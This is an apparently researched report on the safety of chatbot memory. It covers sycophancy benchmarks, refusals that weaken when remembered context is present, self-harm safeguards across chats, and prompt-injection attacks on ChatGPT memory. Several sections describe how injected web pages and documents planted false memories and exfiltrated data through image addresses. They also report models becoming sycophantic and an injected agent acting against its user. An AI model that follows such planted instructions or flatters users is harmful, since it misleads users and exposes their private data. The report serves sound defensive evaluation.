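The first row presumably shows how much the answers vary between runs. Compared with that variation, memory has a small effect on science questions and a very large one on moral dilemmas. GPT-5.2 chose the accepted answer to 94.8 per cent of the dilemmas without context and 55.7 per cent with Mem0's notes; guessing would get about half right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed to the user's view in 1.6 per cent of cases with the whole conversation and 40.2 per cent with Mem0. All five models tested became more sycophantic with memory.

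Length can't explain this, because Mem0 supplied only 47 tokens per dilemma on average. The problem was what it left out. Suppose a user claims that antibiotics cure colds, and the assistant explains that they don't work on viruses. A system that stores only what users say might keep "User believes antibiotics cure colds" and lose the explanation. (This example is invented.)

Bensal and colleagues found support for this account by varying the conversations. When the assistant argued against the mistake instead of supporting it, sycophancy on the dilemmas fell only from 43.7 to 42.1 per cent with Mem0, but from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent with Zep, which appears to store more of what the assistant says. When the user also admitted the mistake, sycophancy with Mem0 fell to 6.9 per cent. A user who accepts a correction without saying so may therefore have the mistake repeated back to her later.

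The label on the text also mattered. In a plain prompt, stored notes led to sycophancy in 27.7 per cent of dilemmas on average, compared with 12.6 per cent for the original conversation. Presenting that same conversation as a set of memories raised the rate to 21.4 per cent. Models evidently give some extra weight to text they receive as memory, even when it is the full conversation.

Memory could also correct a model's mistakes. When the user was right and the model was at first wrong, the model switched to the correct answer in 87 per cent of dilemmas when given Mem0's notes, compared with 72 per cent when given the whole conversation. These figures are imprecise because few of the initial answers to the dilemmas were wrong.

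The researchers tried three remedies on Mem0:

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas | Accuracy on a separate test of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may contain opinions or mistakes | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's replies included when storing notes | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary of the conversation in place of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summary reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds without making recall worse, but it isn't ready for a product because it has no way to reconcile a new conversation with older summaries. With the other remedy, including the assistant's replies, the software often recorded the mistake and its correction together as one confused opinion of the user's. There are no results for either remedy on MemOS or Zep.

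MIST is a deliberately hard test because every conversation contains a mistake that bears directly on the later question, while real histories are mostly about other things. Its result about summaries is still relevant to the consumer products, since the 2026 redesigns moved ChatGPT from notes to a summary and Claude from a summary to individual entries. MIST can't show whether either change affected sycophancy, because whether corrections are kept could depend on how good the entries or summary are. Both companies could easily check this by having a user state a mistake, correcting it, and looking at what the product stored.

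### Memories in the wrong conversation

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for leakage as well as sycophancy, or excessive agreement. Leakage occurs when a model brings a remembered fact into a conversation where it doesn't belong, such as when someone asks about a blood test and the answer dwells on her trouble with chemistry at school. The test included 200 cases of possible leakage, 200 of possible sycophancy and 100 in which the model needed to use a memory to answer well.

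The median failure rate was 53 per cent for leakage and about 98 per cent for sycophancy. These figures don't measure how often memory causes failures in ordinary conversations, because the researchers used a search procedure that favoured combinations of memories and questions on which models failed. They also gave each model three attempts at every leakage and sycophancy case and counted a failure if any attempt went wrong. GPT-5.2, which had the lowest failure rates on both, failed 36 per cent of sycophancy cases with one attempt and 59 per cent with three.

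The comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. In a sample of 50 cases, the researchers kept the questions but replaced the memories with ones from other cases. Sycophancy rates across models fell from 59–100 per cent to 6–42 per cent. So the failures depended mostly on the particular memories, which the researchers had matched closely to the questions.

A further test removed the memories altogether for five models, and sycophancy fell to about 30 per cent on average. That figure may be too high, because the model that graded the answers still saw the memories. It could mark an answer as sycophantic for agreeing with a belief that the tested model had never received.

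PersistBench's most useful addition is its 100 cases where memory should help. GPT-5.2 leaked in only 4 per cent of the leakage cases but failed to make full use of relevant memories in 23 per cent of the helpful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked in 18 per cent and failed in just 2 per cent of the helpful cases. When the researchers kept only the memories most similar to the question, average leakage fell from 50 per cent to zero and sycophancy from 88 to 14 per cent, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20 to 97 per cent. A developer could therefore get an excellent safety score with a memory feature that is barely useful, so safety scores for memory should be reported with usefulness scores.

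### Harmless memories and harmful requests

OpenAI's system cards left open whether remembered details could weaken a model's refusals. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that memories can do this even when they are truthful and innocent. The researchers sent the same harmful requests to models with and without memories of ordinary conversations about work, hobbies and plans. They kept the prompt wording the same and supplied only three memories at a time, which limits how much the extra length could have affected the results.

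GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5 per cent of requests without memory and to between 24.5 and 29.3 per cent with it, depending on the memory software. Across five models, the researchers report increases of 15.8 to 243.7 per cent. These are relative increases, unlike the figures from Jain and colleagues. The largest was for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose rate of harmful answers rose from 9.0 to 30.9 per cent, or about 22 percentage points.

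The effect was strongest when the memories and the request were about similar subjects. Guo and colleagues argue that a related memory supplies an innocent explanation for the request, so the model treats the request as reasonable. When the subjects were unrelated, harmful answers stayed level or became less common, which fits this explanation.

The result shows that a developer can't assume a refusal rate measured on an empty account will hold for an account with a history. It doesn't show that memory would help someone build a weapon, because the requests came from general safety tests and the experiment had no equivalent of the monitors that OpenAI runs on top of its models.

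### Why API results may not carry over to the app

In all of these experiments, researchers put the remembered text into the model's input themselves, usually through an API. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini users get answers from a larger system that surrounds the model with hidden instructions, filters and tools. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this difference in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same questions to seven chatbot systems through both the website and the API. They switched memory off, opened a new chat each time and submitted both versions within seconds of each other.

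Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than on the website, and repeated answers agreed slightly more often. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The researchers tried to close it by adding published copies of the products' system prompts and by changing the API's settings, but neither worked reliably. They couldn't confirm that the website and the API used the same version of each model, so version differences may explain part of the gap.

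A failure rate from an API test is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in the app, even without memory. The change in that rate when memory is turned on may carry over better to the app, because the tests with and without memory both lack the same parts of the product. Pulipaka and colleagues found some support for this when they repeated part of PersistBench with system prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. GPT-5.2's rate of sycophancy was 58 per cent with all three prompts. But a company can also give its product special instructions for handling memories, as Anthropic reportedly did when it launched Claude's memory, and these could make the change smaller or larger.

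Wang and colleagues cite *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) for evidence that a model without stored history can answer the same prompt differently from ChatGPT or Gemini in real users' sessions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that companies often update models without announcing it, so tests run on different dates may not be testing the same system, even if the model's name is the same.

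Asking users whether memory has changed the answers is easier, but it probably isn't enough. *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people over several sessions, found that participants whose chatbot had memory rated its responses about as appropriate as the control group did, and reported no more regret about what they had shared or decided. This is mildly reassuring about people's experience, but excessive agreement is hard for users to notice.

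The most realistic test would use the app itself. Volunteers who have used ChatGPT for months could ask the same question in an ordinary chat and in a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized", then give both answers to a blind grader. This test couldn't include a condition that replaces the user's memory with irrelevant text, because the app doesn't allow it. The tester would also have to run the unpersonalised version first and use each question only once in the ordinary chat, because ChatGPT may remember the test.

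## Self-harm and distress across separate conversations

Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday night that she no longer wants to live. On Tuesday she opens a new chat and asks a question that would be harmless from almost anyone else. A model without memory has no basis for answering her differently from other users, but one with memory could connect the question to Monday's conversation, ask whether she is safe and leave out details that might endanger her.

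Memory can also make distress worse. Once a delusion is in a user's profile, starting a new chat is no longer enough to get a fresh response. A lonely user may grow attached to a chatbot that brings up her mother's name and last week's argument, and may call her friends less often.

A test within one conversation can't detect either effect, because it starts without a history and ends before anything can carry over. Testers need at least two conversations, and should run the second both with memory on and with it off.

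Common Sense Media found evidence of the harmful effect in Meta AI, a rival chatbot, whose memory focused on the most worrying parts of teenagers' conversations, such as self-harm and extreme weight-loss goals, and repeatedly brought them up. The most serious claims of this kind about ChatGPT come from lawsuits.

### Lawsuits that blame memory

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their teenage son, Adam. Godoy (2025), in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide*, reported their allegation that OpenAI knew features that remembered past interactions, imitated empathy and offered sycophantic validation would endanger vulnerable users without safeguards, and launched them anyway. The Los Angeles Times (2025) quoted their claim that ChatGPT cultivated a relationship with Adam while "drawing him away from his real-life support system". *Raine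 v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project) includes claims of defective design and failure to warn.

According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024. ChatGPT already had saved memories at that point, but chat-history memory didn't arrive until April 2025. Judging memory's part in the case therefore requires knowing which feature was active and what text it added.

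Two complaints from June 2026 allege that OpenAI stored and profiled users' messages. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man who survived a suicide attempt after weeks of delusions. It alleges that OpenAI's systems built a "psychiatric profile" of him, to which GPT-4o adapted. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a user named Alice, who died by suicide. It alleges that OpenAI stored months of her disclosures and never alerted a crisis provider.

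OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that it extended its sympathies to the Raine family and was reviewing the filing. In a later statement about such lawsuits, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement while the facts emerged in court. It called the cases complex and wrote that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

All of these claims are allegations. Even if a court accepted the plaintiffs' account of the conversations, it would still have to separate the effect of memory from that of the model, since GPT-4o could be sycophantic without memory. The best evidence would be the remembered text in each conversation's input, because an expert could replay the conversations with and without that text. Outsiders don't have those records, but the parties to a lawsuit may be able to obtain them.

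### OpenAI's tests of October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the model's responses. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that responses fell short of the company's standards 65 to 80 per cent less often than before the update.

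| Area | Estimated reduction in real use | Reduction compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Automated tests: responses that met OpenAI's standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% before, 97% after |

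The columns use different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the previous version of GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so a small difference between two models would mean little.

OpenAI chose hard cases for the automated tests, so a score of 27 per cent doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed most users with these symptoms. Such conversations are rare but affect many people because ChatGPT has so many users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

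Two of these test sets were new, one for emotional reliance and one for psychosis, mania and delusions. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), neither existed when the August version launched, so the company ran both on that version afterwards. It also made both areas part of its standard testing for future models. This was an improvement on May 2025, when OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

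OpenAI doesn't mention memory or separate conversations in either document. The estimates from real use probably include many people who had memory on, which makes them more relevant to the product than a laboratory score. But OpenAI didn't report separate results for memory on and off, or explain how much of a user's history its graders received. If they read only the current conversation, they would have judged Tuesday's ordinary answer acceptable, even though the woman had disclosed suicidal thoughts on Monday.

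OpenAI tested long conversations that it chose as likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models remained over 95 per cent reliable. The test addresses the known tendency of safeguards to weaken as a chat goes on, but a test within one chat can't show what carries over to the next.

### Anthropic's tests without the system prompt

Anthropic published its wellbeing evaluations in December 2025. It tested responses to single messages, then to conversations in which the user gradually reveals more. In a third test, the model had to continue real conversations about mental health or self-harm that an older Claude model had sometimes handled badly. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button.

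| Share of appropriate responses | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several messages | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations continued from the middle | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three tests used different material, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the models' scores were almost equal on single messages but far apart when the models had to deal with earlier conversation. Single-message tests alone would have made Opus 4.1 look nearly as safe as its successors. Memory also gives a model earlier material, so single-message scores are weak evidence of how it will behave with memory on.

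Anthropic ran these evaluations without Claude's system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. This makes models easier to compare, because the company can change the prompt at any time and a better score might otherwise come from better instructions. The results are also relevant to developers who use Claude in their own products without Anthropic's prompt.

The disadvantage is that no one using the Claude app talks to the model without the app's prompt, which includes guidance on sensitive conversations. A separate classifier can also display a banner with crisis resources, so users may get safer responses than the scores suggest. But the tests almost certainly left out the memory summary too, because the app's software supplies it, so the scores wouldn't show whether the summary reinforced a delusion.

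Anthropic announced in October that it had tested memory on wellbeing topics, but its December post doesn't mention memory. It could test both the bare model, to show what training achieved, and the full app with memory on and off, to show what users encounter.

The third test comes closest to the problem of memory. Anthropic compared it to steering a ship that is already moving, because a model tends to stay consistent with replies it treats as its own. When Anthropic used the same method to test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10 per cent of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. Some conversations may have needed little correction, because Anthropic hadn't selected only those with bad replies, but the company acknowledged significant room for improvement. These results suggest that a history of agreement could be hard to undo. A memory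 summary might have a weaker effect because it doesn't contain the model's earlier replies word for word, or a stronger one if it presents the user's belief as fact.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises researchers to count both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals as failures. With memory, unnecessary refusals could continue for months. Someone who described a crisis in March might still get a warning and a helpline number in June when she asks about her cat's medicine.

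### What happened when testers opened a new chat

Common Sense Media tested Claude across separate conversations, using accounts that represented teenagers, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. Testing finished on 25 February 2026. Within a single chat, it found Claude's response to a crisis strong and consistent. Claude tended to take earlier signs of distress into account when a later question might otherwise have seemed innocent.

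That protection often disappeared in a new chat. Testers who had shown clear signs of suicidal thinking could start again and immediately get detailed answers to dangerous questions that Claude had just refused. Claude remembered other things about them, but its memory had "holes" on safety topics even when the feature was on. Common Sense Media observed the problem consistently across testers but didn't publish a failure rate, either overall or separately for memory on and off.

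The design of Claude's memory at the time may explain much of this. The summary updated only once every 24 hours, so a disclosure made a minute earlier might not have reached it. Anthropic had also designed memory to avoid sensitive topics, which protects privacy but leaves out the information that would have prompted caution. Free accounts didn't receive the summary until 2 March, after testing had ended, so the finding about the summary presumably came from the paid accounts.

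Since Anthropic's July 2026 redesign, Claude updates memories during a chat, which should reduce the delay. The conflict with privacy remains because Claude still doesn't store health information by default.

Common Sense Media warned that deleting remembered details may also weaken Claude's protections. In its detailed findings, it describes the resulting responses only as "potentially less restricted", so the risk is plausible but unmeasured. A user's false claim to be an adult can have a similar effect, because it could end up in the profile. When testers avoided questions about their age, Claude assumed they were teenagers and adjusted its answers.

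There is less evidence about Gemini. For Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* (2025), a tester expressed suicidal thoughts and then asked a question that was dangerous in that context. Gemini responded to the first message with crisis contacts, then answered the question in detail. The assessors blamed "memory problems", but both messages were in the same short chat, so the first was almost certainly still in the model's input and the model probably failed to use it. Teenagers' accounts didn't save activity by default, and the assessment contains no test of whether a disclosure in one chat affected another.

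Two months later, Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory assessed all three chatbots, along with Meta AI, as sources of mental health support for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated this use an unacceptable risk. According to the Common Sense Media (2025) press release, the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions. Explicit statements are the easiest for a memory system to keep. A series of small hints spread over a week would be harder to recognise and store.

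### OpenAI's safety summaries

On 14 May 2026, thirteen months after ChatGPT gained chat-history memory, OpenAI announced a separate system for carrying warning signs between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. The system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

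OpenAI distinguishes these safety summaries from personalisation and long-term memory. They are still a form of persistent memory, but they should affect an answer only in a rare emergency, unlike a memory profile, which might help ChatGPT recommend a restaurant. This separation could avoid the problem that Common Sense Media found in Claude, because OpenAI can keep a disclosure out of someone's everyday profile and still use it to protect them.

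OpenAI's safety summaries also reduce the user's control. *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* warns that turning off memory and personalisation does not turn off these safety features. OpenAI keeps the summaries "only for a limited time" but gives no number of days, whereas if a user turns off chat-history memory, it schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. The May announcement doesn't mention a way for users to read or correct a safety summary.

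Even an "Unpersonalized" temporary chat may therefore draw on memory when the subject is distress. A new account with no earlier conversations would give testers a safer comparison.

OpenAI reported these gains in safe responses on tests that imitated high-risk situations. The results across several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI didn't give starting rates or say whether the gains were relative or in percentage points. The last two columns show the highest starting rate possible under each interpretation, since no score can exceed 100 per cent.

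| Test | Reported gain | Highest starting rate if the gain is relative | Highest starting rate if it is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, several conversations | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Harm to others, several conversations | 52% | 66% | 48% |
| Suicide and self-harm, one long conversation | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% | 86% | 84% |

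A relative gain of 39 per cent would raise a score of 72 per cent to the maximum of 100 per cent (72 × 1.39 ≈ 100). On either reading, before the changes ChatGPT failed at least 28 per cent of the suicide and self-harm tests that spanned several conversations. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably lower. Even so, the problem was substantial, which is not clear from the reported gain alone.

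The final scores are more uncertain because the reported gain could be relative or in percentage points. If ChatGPT had started at 40 per cent on the suicide and self-harm tests, it would have reached about 56 per cent with a relative gain and 79 per cent with a gain in percentage points. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the safety context more carefully, and didn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the summaries.

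In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more for anyone whom a summary describes wrongly. If a novelist discusses a character's suicide and the summary attributes the suicidal intent to her, ChatGPT might respond to her more cautiously for reasons she can't discover.

In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries, which is reassuring for most people. A more demanding test would look only at people who had recently been in distress and now had an ordinary question, because they are the most likely to receive unnecessary warnings.

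### ChatGPT for Teens with memory on

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for the accounts of users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, with memory on by default. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). ChatGPT generally refused to provide methods of self-harm, but it often failed to direct teenagers to help. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 prompts called for a crisis resource. After the launch, 74 per cent of responses to those prompts suggested a helpline, a professional or another medical resource, compared with 77 per cent before.

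OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The institute published no comparison with memory off, so its results can't show whether memory made the responses better or worse. Its testers also ran hundreds of prompts about many different conditions on a single account, so with memory on, ChatGPT could have accumulated a history that no real teenager would have.

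The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that alerts to parents seem to depend more on an account's accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations of up to an hour. The parents' accounts received no alerts. Two older accounts, which the testers had used for weeks, produced four alerts in total, one of which came three days after the first crisis-level disclosure.

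If that is right, the safeguard is weakest for someone who discloses a crisis for the first time. But there are other possible explanations. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and only some of the new accounts had been linked that long. The older accounts had also sent 792 prompts that called for a crisis resource, enough that they might have produced a few alerts even if history played no part.

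In another test, a tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to be joking and told ChatGPT to forget everything. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from memory and recommended speaking to an adult. The institute wants OpenAI to treat such a request as a possible sign of danger instead of a routine edit. It is unclear whether a safety summary survived the deletion. If one did, ChatGPT could still have recognised the risk in a later chat, but its reply misled the teenager into thinking the disclosure was gone. If none did, a single message erased the warning.

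## Planted memories and theft of remembered data

Someone other than the user can sometimes use prompt injection to change what a chatbot remembers, by hiding instructions in the text of a web page or shared document.

Without memory, the damage from instructions hidden in a web page usually ends with the conversation. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a page, and hidden text on it makes the chatbot recommend a fraudulent shop. The instruction is gone once she closes the chat. But if the hidden text gets the chatbot to save a note that she trusts this shop, the note will still be there next month when she asks where to buy a pram, and by then she will have no reason to suspect the page.

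Memory also gives an attacker more to steal. To steal data, an attacker needs a way to get instructions into the model's input, private information within the model's reach, and a way to send that information out. A memory profile supplies the private information even when the user has typed nothing personal in the conversation. The amount has grown since 2024, when ChatGPT kept only short notes. In a help page from October 2026, OpenAI lists files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that memory can use. ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word web searches. Because this sends some of those details outside the chat in normal use, it probably makes a leak harder to detect.

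A developer can try to block any of the three, so when a company announces a fix, a reviewer needs to know which one the fix blocks.

### Rehberger's findings of 2024

In *ChatGPT*, a May 2024 post on Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger described trying to plant memories through a connected Google document, an uploaded image and a web page. The document and the image worked. He could create dozens of false memories at once, and ChatGPT used them in new conversations. An injected instruction could also delete all of a user's memories. The main visible sign was a "Memory updated" notice, which users could click to see what had changed.

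Planting a memory through the web page was harder. ChatGPT at first refused to save anything from it, and Rehberger got past the refusal only some of the time. He concluded that OpenAI had quietly strengthened the protection on browsing but not on the other two routes, and that this protection probably depended on a language model recognising the attack. He recommended that ChatGPT stop using tools automatically once outside text had entered the chat, a rule that would hold however an attacker worded the text.

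OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He disagreed, because outsiders could alter a record that affected all of a user's later conversations. If planting memories is a model safety issue, though, a system card would be a natural place to report how often it succeeds.

In June 2024 he sent OpenAI a demonstration in which a web page planted a memory that made ChatGPT's Mac app copy the user's later messages, and ChatGPT's replies, to an outside server. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the copying was invisible and continued in new chats.

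The attack used a flaw reported to OpenAI in April 2023, which let ChatGPT leak data through the addresses of images it displayed. OpenAI added a check on these addresses that December, but this protected only the web version. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the Android and Mac apps released in 2024 had the same flaw.

OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, about three months after the demonstration. The fix blocked the route used to steal data, but a web page or document could still plant a memory. Rehberger found that this remained possible in May 2025.

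### Stealing past conversations

The 2024 attack captured only what people wrote after the attacker planted a memory. Chat-history memory, which arrived in April 2025, let attackers reach older conversations too. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger showed that a malicious PDF or web page could make ChatGPT send out the part of its memory profile that covered recent conversations. The same method could also expose saved memories and the profile's other sections, and the attacker didn't have to plant anything first.

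The weakness was again in the address check, which approved some sites where an outsider could see incoming data. Rehberger had reported this in October 2024, six months before ChatGPT gained chat-history memory. That feature made the flaw more serious by giving ChatGPT more information that an attacker could steal, so a reviewer of a new memory feature should ask which reported but unfixed flaws it makes worse.

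Rehberger asked OpenAI about a fix several times in the month before he published, but received no update. He noticed changes to the check, so OpenAI may have been working on a fix. He withheld the text of the attack and recommended that OpenAI publish its list of approved sites.

### Tenable's report of November 2025

The security company Tenable tested a ChatGPT design that should have protected users' memories. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT*, when ChatGPT opened a web page, it had a second model, SearchGPT, read the page. A hostile page could therefore mislead only SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories.

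SearchGPT's answer went back into the conversation, where ChatGPT treated it as part of its own earlier reply and could follow instructions inside it. Tenable used this to make ChatGPT save a memory that caused it to leak private information with every later response. The researchers also found another way past the address check.

Users could be attacked without visiting a suspicious site. In one demonstration, the user asked ChatGPT to summarise a blog post, and a comment under the post contained the hostile text. In another, ChatGPT found hostile text while searching the web to answer an innocent question.

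Tenable listed seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques and worked with OpenAI to fix some of them. It did most of the research on GPT-4o but confirmed that several demonstrations still worked with GPT-5. Tenable labels its memory demonstration as GPT-4o, so that demonstration is weaker evidence that planting memories still worked with GPT-5.

| Finding | What an attacker could do | What OpenAI changed | What remained when the finding was published |
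|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace The Red, May 2024 | Plant or delete memories | Apparently added some protection to browsing | Planting through documents and images; sometimes through web pages |
| Embrace The Red, September 2024 | Copy future conversations from the Mac app | Blocked the way out | Planting |
| Embrace The Red, 2025 | Steal details of past conversations | Changes to the address check, effect unclear | No confirmed fix |
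| Tenable, November 2025 | Plant a memory that leaked data in every response | Fixed some of the seven findings | Several demonstrations still worked with GPT-5 |

### Other products and other ways in

The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches Atlas* summarises October 2025 research by the security company LayerX on Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. LayerX reported that a malicious site could plant instructions in Atlas's memory through cross-site request forgery, in which a site makes the browser send a command to a service where the user is logged in. Training the model to ignore hidden instructions wouldn't prevent this, because the command doesn't have to go through the model.

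Evidence on Claude comes from coding agents, which store their memory in files. *Bad Memory in Agents* tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with two Claude and two GPT models. It was hard to make an agent overwrite its own memory using outside text, but instructions already in the files reliably affected current and later sessions. The attacks' success rate varied widely between systems and models. This suggests that developers should focus on controlling what enters memory, since the agents resisted malicious instructions much less once they were stored.

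The result may not apply to the Claude app. Hostile text would have had to survive summarising to get into the daily summary the app used in 2025. The individual entries that replaced the summary in July 2026 are closer to the ChatGPT design that Rehberger attacked in 2024.

Rehberger attacked ChatGPT's browsing with a hidden instruction that takes effect only after the user sends a later message, a technique he had already described for Gemini. He did the Gemini work before Gemini had persistent memory, so it isn't evidence that anyone could plant a memory there. But Gemini can also combine outside text with remembered details, and Google's January 2026 paper on Personal Intelligence reported no measurement of its resistance to prompt injection. To assess Gemini or the Claude app, a tester would need to find out whether outside text can make the product save a memory, whether the product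 notifies the user, and what it can send out afterwards.

### ChatGPT agent launched without memory

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent without memory in July 2025 because of the risk of data theft. The agent could act on websites and read connected accounts, so a successful attack could do more harm than one on an ordinary chat.

Withholding memory from an agent is a stronger protection than training the model to resist attacks, because an agent can't leak a memory profile it never receives. However, users then have to explain their preferences again, and the measure doesn't protect emails or documents in connected accounts.

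In the agent's system card, OpenAI also reported how often the model resisted attacks embedded in web pages. Operator, which appears in the last two columns, was OpenAI's earlier browsing agent.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions or attempts to extract data, text browser | 99.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
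| Resisted extraction of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Resisted extraction of data it would have to fetch, visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The agent did worst on the two tests of data extraction. It failed in 22 per cent of cases when the data was already in the conversation and in 33 per cent when it had to fetch the data. On both, it did slightly or clearly worse than the o3 version of Operator.

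If OpenAI had left memory on, the model's input would have included a memory profile. The 78 per cent result, for data already in the input, is the closest available guide to how well the model would have protected that profile, though OpenAI did not report testing with one. For memory that the agent had to search for, the 67 per cent test would be the closer comparison.

These figures cover only the model, as OpenAI stated in the card. The product also had automated monitors and filters, limits on network access, requests for the user's confirmation, and a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user stopped paying attention. If the monitors caught nine in ten of the attacks that got past the model, the failure rate for data already in the conversation would fall from 22 to 2.2 per cent. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI gave no success rate for the monitors,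 and a determined attacker would look for an attack that defeated both the model and the monitors.

The tests with the visual browser were also based on scenarios that OpenAI found during red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary browsing. Several outside security organisations also attacked the agent, but OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping future attackers. That is a good reason to keep the methods secret, but a weaker one for leaving out how often attacks succeeded against the complete product.

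### What happened to the restriction

OpenAI had left open the option of reversing the decision, but it is hard to establish whether or when it did so for this agent. OpenAI's release notes page *ChatGPT agent* (2025) records that Enterprise and Edu customers gained access on 8 August 2025. OpenAI's general release notes from late August 2025 to the end of October 2026 contain no entry announcing that memory was turned on for the agent.

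The restriction still applied to at least one version of the agent three months after launch. *ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI's release notes for the browser, stated on 21 October 2025 that agent mode could not "read or write ChatGPT memories". This went beyond the reason given in July, because a ban on writing also stops the agent from saving a planted memory. No later entry, through March 2026, announces an end to the restriction.

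The wording left a gap, however, because Atlas could also keep "browser memories", details from the websites a person visited, if the user turned them on. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* says these are separate from ChatGPT memories and have their own controls. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), OpenAI said agent mode had become more useful by "working with your browsing context". It is unclear whether that context included browser memories. If it did, an attacker would have had another store of personal details to target.

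The Atlas announcement warned that the safeguards would not stop every attack and referred readers to the July system card for an account of the red teaming. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) quoted a similar warning that users saw in agent mode. Willison (2025), in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, asked for a detailed explanation of the defences, because OpenAI seemed to rely mainly on users watching the agent constantly. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, provided an explanation the next day.

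In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a more systematic defence, in which the company trained a model to invent attacks on the browser agent and then trained the agent to resist them. In one attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The post gives no success rates from before or after the new training and doesn't discuss memory. If prompt injection is a permanent problem, OpenAI's reason for disabling memory in July still applied, and turning memory back on would require evidence that the remaining risk was acceptable.

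Other products combined memory with automated research during the same period:

| Date | Product | Use of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Disabled at launch |
| 25 September 2025 | Pulse, which did research overnight and delivered summaries | Required saved memories and chat history |
| 21 October 2025 | Agent mode in Atlas | Could not read or write ChatGPT memories |
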